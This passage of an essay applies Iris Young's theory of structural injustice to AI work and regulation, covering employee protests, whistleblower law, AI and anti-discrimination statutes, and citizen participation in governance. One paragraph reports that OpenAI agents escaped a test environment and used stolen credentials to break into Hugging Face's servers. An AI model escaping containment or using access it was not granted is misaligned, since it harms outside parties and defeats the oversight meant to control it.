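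AI may make all this harder. Berliner Gazette's *Tech Workers Against Big Tech*, which draws on 17 in-depth interviews, argues that technology workers won concessions because companies depended on their skills, and that AI now threatens this bargaining power. One of Widder's interviewees said in 2022 that engineers could safely be stubborn about ethics, because every developer he knew had found work even in the 2008 crash. A junior developer could hardly say that now. But the few people who understand the most advanced AI systems still have plenty of bargaining power, and much of the recent protest has come from them.

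Protests by AI company employees have mostly concerned the dangers of advanced AI. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked almost $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI gave way after journalists reported on the demand.

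In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning letter that got more than 100 million views within days. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), three senators with very different views on AI then backed the same bill. The letter had its effect by reaching politicians, not by changing Anthropic from within. A resignation over a résumé screener would probably not attract as much attention.

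### The dismissals at OpenAI

The most disputed recent case followed OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, to investigate. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

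OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. In a public statement reported by Chan (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

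The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says the stated reason for her dismissal was that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety before its short-term interests.

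In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking information about the company's Astra model to a news site. They feared that OpenAI would use the affair to limit outside auditors, and wrote that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They added that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the petition Pacing the Frontier, which took up Wang's term "pacing". The petition suggests that many of their colleagues shared some of their concerns, but not that those colleagues accept their account of the dismissals.

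Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. A company has good reasons to control access to email and confidential research, and it may have to keep the details of a personnel case private. The researchers have an obvious interest in defending their own account, but outsiders can't check OpenAI's account because it has refused to name a specific violation. Young's theory should not be used as an excuse to leave the question unanswered. If OpenAI punished people for honest work with an auditor, it wronged them, and liability is the right model for that part of the case.

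The effect on other employees does not depend entirely on the answer. Someone who doesn't know which conversations with an auditor are acceptable will probably talk to auditors less. Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar uncertainty about OpenAI's dismissal of a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that retaliation is almost impossible to prove in such cases.

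The law gives employees limited help. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worry AI researchers are not illegal. California passed a law in 2025 that covers some AI workers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments reduced the number of people it protects. The law mainly concerns catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, so it would not protect the engineer with the résumé test.

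### Who bears the risk

These cases support a serious objection to bringing Young's model into the workplace. Owners and executives decide what a company sells and keep most of the profit. If we tell employees they share responsibility for the result, we ask them to correct people who can fire them. A company might even welcome this, since an ethics course for engineers costs less than changing a profitable product.

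Young would reply that the chief executive's responsibility is just as great after the engineer has spoken up, and that it was greater than the engineer's to begin with because of her power and privilege. This is a good answer in theory, but attention is limited in practice, and a company that spends a year discussing its engineers' responsibilities may spend less time on its owners'.

Recording a test result, telling colleagues and asking who will maintain a system are normally safe, and an engineer who never does any of them has little excuse. Refusing a task or resigning, however, could leave her without a job. Young expects more of people who can accept change without serious hardship, so an engineer with savings and a permanent visa has more reason to take that risk than a colleague whose family would have to leave the country.

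Acting together lowers the risk for each person. Suppose a team has twenty engineers and the company can replace two a month. If one of them refuses to release the résumé screener, the company can dismiss her and carry on. If twelve refuse, replacing them would take six months, and fixing the fault would probably be cheaper. But the first person to speak takes the largest risk without knowing whether anyone will follow, which makes it hard to get from one to twelve.

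Those who run the company bear much of the responsibility for solving this problem. They can let employees decline certain projects, as one respondent's employer in Widder's survey did for all military work. They can put in writing what staff may tell an outside auditor. When an employee is dismissed after making a complaint, they can have someone other than that employee's manager review the decision. Engineers can fairly object that a chief executive who asks them to take responsibility but refuses them such protection has not yet done her own part.

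## Structural injustice and the public regulation of AI

A legislature can force technology companies to protect engineers who report faults, to test their products and to let outsiders examine them. It is less clear what such rules should aim at. Most existing rules try to prevent harm or to put principles such as transparency into practice. Himmelreich and Lim argue that people who govern AI should start from structural injustice instead, and they compare this approach with the other two.

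### Harms and benefits

Regulators often borrow a test from medical research, asking whether a system risks making people worse off than they would be without it and whether its benefits outweigh that risk. Himmelreich and Lim object that this test leaves out effects on groups. For example, some marketing presents historically Black neighbourhoods in New York as dangerous and exotic places to visit. This can strengthen stereotypes about Black Americans even if it harms no particular resident and helps a Black owner profit from letting out his apartment.

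A defender of the test can reply that harms too small to notice in one person's life still add up. If a stereotype lowers the chance of getting a job by one in a thousand for each of 100,000 people, about 100 fewer of them will get jobs. Such an effect is hard to measure, but someone who thinks about structures has the same difficulty.

Himmelreich and Lim add that a technology can be wrong even when it benefits people. They imagine an employer who secretly tracks what workers eat and how they exercise, and uses AI to serve them healthier lunches. This is a weaker example of wrong without harm than it seems, because they define harm as a setback to someone's interests, and people have an interest in deciding who watches them.

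Their best objection concerns how to add up harms and benefits. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a man, Jones, who has had an accident in a television station's transmission room. The station can spare him an hour of terrible pain only by interrupting its broadcast of a football match. If small pleasures add up without limit, a large enough audience would justify leaving him in pain. Most people disagree, but explaining why requires a contested moral theory, so the test is less simple than it first seems.

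Young's theory of structural injustice doesn't settle such trade-offs either. If the hospital software predicts illness instead of spending, it selects more Black patients but is somewhat worse at finding expensive ones. The theory gives a hospital that wants to control costs a reason to make that change, but no way to decide how much of one aim to give up for the other.

The structural approach is more useful for finding out what to fix. Himmelreich and Lim distinguish the causes that produced an injustice from those that maintain it now, and they want reformers to concentrate on the second kind. Someone who assessed only harm could establish that the hospital software passed over sick Black patients. Someone who looked for maintaining causes would also ask why the health system still spends less on these patients, and might recommend clinics closer to their homes. This is a good reason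 to add structural analysis to harm assessment, but a regulator that stopped measuring harm would lose its easiest way of telling whether a rule had worked.

### Lists of principles

Companies, governments and professional bodies have also published many lists of values for AI. Himmelreich and Lim think such lists are a weak basis for governing it. A professional body such as the Association for Computing Machinery can tell its members to avoid discrimination, but it lacks the means to work out what that requires in each case, or to reward or enforce compliance. The people involved also hold competing values, and the few they all share tend to be too vague to guide anyone. Google's pledge not to build AI weapons was specific enough, but the company dropped it when its priorities changed.

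Company principles are weak mainly because no court or regulator enforces them. Vague rules can still work, since many constitutions ban discrimination in a single sentence and courts have spent decades working out what it means.

Himmelreich and Lim instead ask whether the people subject to a power could accept the reasons for it. A rejected job applicant could then demand to know who chose the criteria, how and why. Their approach also helps to interpret values such as diversity. By itself, "diversity" gives an employer no more reason to care about gender than about hair colour, but a theory of justice explains that women have faced lasting disadvantages and people with brown hair have not. Employers and applicants will often disagree about which reasons are acceptable, however, so some public body still has to decide.

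### Whether the law looks for culprits

In *Political Responsibility and Tech Governance*, Browne argues that current rules mostly serve to identify a party at fault, and so miss injustices that nobody can trace to a particular party. For example, when a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors could ask whether the safety driver had been watching the road. But nobody had the job of asking which decisions people should keep making as machines take over more of them.

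The main laws that apply to automated decisions in late 2026, or soon will, partly bear her out:

| Law | What it requires | Who must answer | Does it reach background conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Risk management, checks on data, human oversight, and an impact assessment by some users | The company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it | Slightly, through the impact assessment |
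| Colorado's law of 2026 (from January 2027) | Notice, an explanation of unfavourable decisions, correction of wrong data and human review | Developers and users | No |
| Illinois employment law (since January 2026) | Notice, no AI with discriminatory effects, no zip codes as a proxy for race or other protected traits | The employer | Slightly, since it recognises that an address can stand in for race |
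| California employment rules (since October 2025) | No automated systems with unjustified discriminatory effects, and records kept for four years | The employer and companies acting as its agents | Only the employer's own criteria |
| US federal law on disparate impact | Justification for hiring rules that exclude a group disproportionately | The employer, and perhaps its software vendor | Only the employer's own criteria |

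Most of the AI Act's duties apply before anyone has come to harm, so it is not a liability law in the usual sense. Companies that supply high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, must check their data for bias whether or not anyone has complained. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The proposal that best fitted Browne's description was a draft directive on AI liability, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025 (Buddeberg 2026, *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*).

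The Act's impact assessments are the strongest evidence against Browne's argument. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance must make an assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe which groups the system is likely to affect, how it could harm those groups, and what they will do if it does. A public hospital that did this well might discover that spending is a poor proxy for illness. But the Act would not require it to spend more on the patients it had neglected, and a private employer that buys a résumé screener doesn't have to make the assessment at all.

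The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess risks to society as a whole. This duty seems broad enough to cover structural injustice, but the EU's code of practice for these models concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and large-scale manipulation.

Colorado has moved in the direction Browne criticises. Its 2024 AI law would have required organisations to assess each important decision system for discrimination every year. After two years of complaints from industry, the legislature replaced it before it took effect. The new version leaves out the assessments and mostly gives individuals ways to challenge decisions made about them.

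### Discrimination without intent

American law on disparate impact is closer to Young's thinking than most AI law is. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled in *Griggs v. Duke Power* that a hiring rule can be illegal because of its effects, even if the employer meant no harm. The employer has to show that the job requires the rule. Applicants can still win by identifying another rule that would serve the employer equally well and exclude fewer of them.

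The company that demanded five unbroken years of programming experience selected women at 60% of the men's rate. Regulators treat a rate below four-fifths as a warning sign, so the company would have to defend its rule. Its defense would probably fail, since total experience seems as good a measure. But most of its applicants were men, and no court would hold the company responsible for that. Disparate-impact law can correct an employer's criteria, but it doesn't reach the schools and families that shaped the applicant pool.

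The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact as little priority as they could. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints against employers, then told its staff to close pending cases that relied on disparate impact alone. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. The president can't repeal the statute, so rejected applicants may still sue employers. But they are in a much weaker position than the commission, because it can demand an employer's records before anyone goes to court.

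The most important private lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

In July 2024 a federal judge in California let Mobley's disparate-impact claims against Workday go ahead but dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination. She reasoned that if employers had handed Workday the task of rejecting applicants, as he alleged, it could be liable as their agent. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants over forty to join the age claim. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

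The case weakens Browne's claim that liability is the wrong tool for injustices spread over many organisations. Mobley couldn't have learned much by suing one employer, but by suing the vendor, Workday, he may be able to show a pattern across all the employers that use its products. If he wins, Workday will have a strong reason to test those products. A victory would not address other things that keep older workers out of jobs, such as a lack of retraining.

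Britain, Browne's main example, has a law that goes further. Since 2011 its public authorities have had to consider how to advance equality of opportunity in everything they do. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken this duty by using facial recognition without checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court didn't require proof that the software was biased or had misidentified anyone. The duty covers background conditions as well as single decisions. But authorities have to consider inequality, not necessarily reduce it, and the duty doesn't bind most private companies.

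Browne's description is too simple, because much of the law is now forward-looking and requires no proof of fault. But she is right that nearly every duty falls on a single organisation and concerns a single system, and that hardly anyone has to address the combined effects of many systems.

### Lay people inside the regulator

Browne wants to give that task to public bodies. Young was wary of relying on the state because she thought governments tend to serve corporations and other private interests. Browne agrees that they often do, but thinks people can change this. Campaigners can draw attention to a problem, but only a state can coordinate the small changes in behaviour that would solve it.

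She also describes "regulatory gifting", a subtler problem than lobbying, in which a government openly reshapes regulation to suit an industry, usually in the name of growth. A 2015 British law, for example, requires many regulators to consider economic growth.

Browne's remedy, in *Putting the Public into the Public Body* (2025), is to give lay people real influence within regulators. Britain already does this to some extent with the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses fertility clinics. By law, its chair, deputy chair and at least half of its members must come from outside the field. Browne thinks its remit is too narrow, because the authority mostly checks whether particular clinics have broken the rules. Some technology companies now pay for employees to freeze their eggs. The authority can check that a clinic stores the eggs safely, but it doesn't assess whether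 such offers will make it harder for women to have children early in their careers.

A citizens' assembly also gives lay people a voice, but for a shorter time. According to newDemocracy's *Forms of Mini-Publics*, its members are chosen by lot to resemble the population, and it usually discusses a single issue and then dissolves. The best-known example is the Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018, whose 99 citizens recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion. Voters could decide the matter only because parliament chose to hold a referendum, and they agreed with the assembly by about two to one. Browne would build features of these assemblies, such as live broadcasts of meetings, into permanent bodies with regulatory powers. Such a body could impose conditions on a product instead of sending a report to a minister. It would also have to speculate about how ordinary uses of a technology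 might combine, even where nobody could trace the results.

This is a sensible answer to the problem of many systems acting together. A permanent regulator could notice that hundreds of employers were using the same hiring model and require the vendor to vary it. But lay control is harder to achieve than a lay majority. Suppose a board has eight lay members and seven experts. If the lay members split evenly and the experts vote together, the experts' side wins eleven to four. Lay members who serve for ten years may also come to think like the industry they oversee, so they would need limited terms and their own advisers.

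Some people would object that such a board takes power from elected politicians. In *Governing at arm's length*, Durose, Justice and Skelcher dispute the common view that bodies at arm's length from government are bound to weaken democracy. They think these bodies can strengthen it if citizens have a real opportunity to engage with them. In Browne's scheme, a parliament would also still create the board, define its powers and be able to abolish it.

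### Other proposals for sharing power

Naudts (2024), in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, bases his proposals on Young's accounts of oppression and inclusive democracy. Young opposed domination because she thought people should have a say in the rules they live under, so Naudts wants those affected by automated decisions to help decide how organisations design and use them. He would begin by asking who decides, who benefits and whose point of view counts as normal. He argues that the law should make organisations publish the answers and let people contest them. It should also support civil society groups, because most people lack the time and knowledge to examine every system that affects them. Historically disadvantaged groups should get more help than others.

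One practice he criticises is leaving rules to "opaque standardization bodies". The AI Act does this by stating requirements in general terms and having private standards organisations, in which companies have many seats, work out the technical details. The organisations' slow progress was one of the Commission's main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. A citizen who wanted a say in those rules would therefore have had more influence by joining a standards committee than by writing to a member of parliament.

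Naudts also insists that participants must be free to conclude that a system should not be built. He warns against treating everyone as a source of data. When Boston used a smartphone app to find potholes, it received few reports from poor and elderly residents, who often had no smartphone. More data would have helped there, but sex workers and political dissidents may have good reasons to stay out of a database, and their interests still count.

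The word "democratise" can hide these differences. *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice* (Lin, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of the word: letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, and governing it democratically.

Wider use of AI can help people who lack a service. Google's eye-screening software has reached patients in India, where there are far too few eye doctors. But wider use of the American hospital software would only have spread its mistake. Letting more people develop AI has a similar drawback, because many new products built on the same model may all reject the same people. Lin has more hope for projects that involve the people affected in deciding what to build. Such projects have produced translation tools for neglected languages, but in company laboratories they tend to be piecemeal and give participants no power over decisions.

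Lin concludes that each meaning includes versions that reduce injustice and versions that entrench it, and warns of "democracy washing", in which the label protects a practice from scrutiny. The distinction is useful because companies mostly promise wider use, which requires them to give up little power. Lin also mentions that Himmelreich, though sympathetic to Young, argued in 2022 that broad and direct public participation is the wrong response to algorithmic injustice.

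Buddeberg's argument is more fundamental than any of these proposals. Drawing on Young and the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, she argues that people share a responsibility not only to follow rules but also to question the norms behind them. The AI Act, for instance, tries to balance fundamental rights against innovation. Buddeberg points out that rights are a matter of justice while innovation looks more like an economic goal, although she acknowledges that the EU's treaties protect innovation and that it has some connection with scientific freedom. She also wants the public to debate whether we should develop AI with rights and responsibilities of its own, or let AI replace a doctor's judgement, before companies decide these questions by selling such systems.

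Somebody does need to ask these questions, and experts have no special authority to answer them. But Buddeberg says little about who should organise the debate or what happens when it ends in disagreement. She admits that many people are probably guided by their own interests and that a few companies control much of public discussion. She replies that a duty to oppose injustice doesn't depend on the chance of success. That may be true, but a government choosing between reforms has to consider which ones will work.

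### Trials of citizen juries

Citizen juries offer some evidence of how lay people deliberate about AI. In 2019 two British juries, with 36 members in total, each spent five days considering whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or able to explain its decisions. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients. For selecting job applicants and deciding which offenders to send on a rehabilitation scheme, they gave explanations at least as much weight. Many experts had assumed that the public wanted explanations in every case, and a general principle of transparency would not have captured the juries' distinction between these uses.

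In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) asked about 20 Brussels residents how an imaginary AI system should ration electricity during a shortage. The residents were paid to attend three eight-hour weekend sessions and spent a third of the time learning from experts and information packs. They then wrote short stories about good or bad futures, illustrated them with an image generator, and listed the households and values that should come first and the conditions for using the system.

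Pop Stefanija and Heyman found that the jury took people's everyday experience seriously and helped them discuss a technical subject. But many participants dropped out, and the method limited what the rest could say. It started from the premise that the system would exist and focused on how to guide it, which left little room to question whether a computer should ration electricity at all. The results also risked being as general as the expert guidelines the jury was meant to improve on. With only one group of 20, nobody can tell how far a different group would have agreed.

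People raise structural questions more readily when organisers leave the subject open. When the Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) asked members of the public what AI for the public good would mean to them, they talked about fairness, community and services that support people. Georgetown Law's *Mechanisms for Including Publics in Administrative Governance* (2025) accordingly recommends that the public take part from when an agency decides what to work on through to when it enforces the rules.

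A citizens' jury can be run well and still have no effect. The 50 members of Britain's Citizens' Biometrics Council deliberated on facial recognition and similar technologies in 2020 and called for a new law and an independent body to oversee them. The government did not open a consultation on such a law until almost five years after the council reported. Canadian assemblies on online speech also recommended a new regulator, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. These temporary groups asked for permanent institutions, which supports Browne's view that advice is not enough. Carnegie UK proposes a more modest solution: attaching citizens' panels to parliaments to make the panels harder for politicians to ignore.

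Whoever organises a panel can also steer it. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* observes that companies' own participation exercises favour orderly discussion that ends in consensus, and argues that the public interest also needs room for open challenge. A company that invites 50 users to improve its chatbot is unlikely to ask them whether it should pay its data workers more. The workers' unions will raise that question without being asked, so panels can't replace unions.

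### Where AI law should stop

A regulator who took structural injustice seriously might never finish investigating. An inquiry into the hospital software would lead to unequal spending, then to the location of clinics, then to housing segregation and wages. A software company can't fix most of these problems, and it would be unfair to fine it for failing to.

One answer is to use structural analysis to set a regulator's priorities and then write duties with clear limits. The law could require the developer to compare its scores with patients' health and change the target if they diverge. It could require the hospital to report any gap in spending to the health authority. The company's duty would end where its control ends, and the problem would pass to someone with more power over it. This works only if the health authority must respond, and current law rarely requires anyone to.

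A related objection is that structural reform belongs to tax, housing and labour policy. This is mostly right in Sandy's case. Even the best law on tenant-screening software would not create any more apartments, and a government that focused on such a law while neglecting housing would help her very little.

But AI can also be part of how a housing market works. Many large American landlords have set rents with RealPage software that drew on private data from competing landlords. White House economists estimated in 2024 that such software cost the affected tenants about $70 a month on average. New York banned the practice in 2025, and RealPage settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to stop using competitors' current data. In this case, regulating an algorithm was also housing policy. The lawsuit relied on ordinary competition law, so liability reached part of the structure once someone had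 traced it.

Another advantage of liability is that companies respond to it. Black and Hispanic rental applicants who paid part of their rent with housing vouchers sued SafeRent, which sells tenant-screening scores, arguing that the scores gave too much weight to credit history and ignored the vouchers. In 2024 the company agreed to pay about $2.3 million and, for five years, to stop scoring voucher holders unless independent experts had validated the method. An appeal to shared responsibility probably would not have achieved this so quickly.

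Duties are much less effective without enforcement. Since 2023 New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. When researchers checked 391 employers, they found audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but nobody could tell which, because the law lets employers judge for themselves whether it applies to them.

Liability and shared responsibility are less opposed than these cases suggest. Himmelreich and Lim point out that someone who spills water on a friend's laptop by pure accident is not to blame but may still have to pay for the repair. In the same way, a legislature can make a vendor correct a harmful product without blaming it. Lawsuits can discourage a company from testing for bias, because the results could become evidence against it, and this approach would reduce that effect. California's employment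 rules address the same problem by letting courts count an employer's tests, and its response to the results, in its favour.
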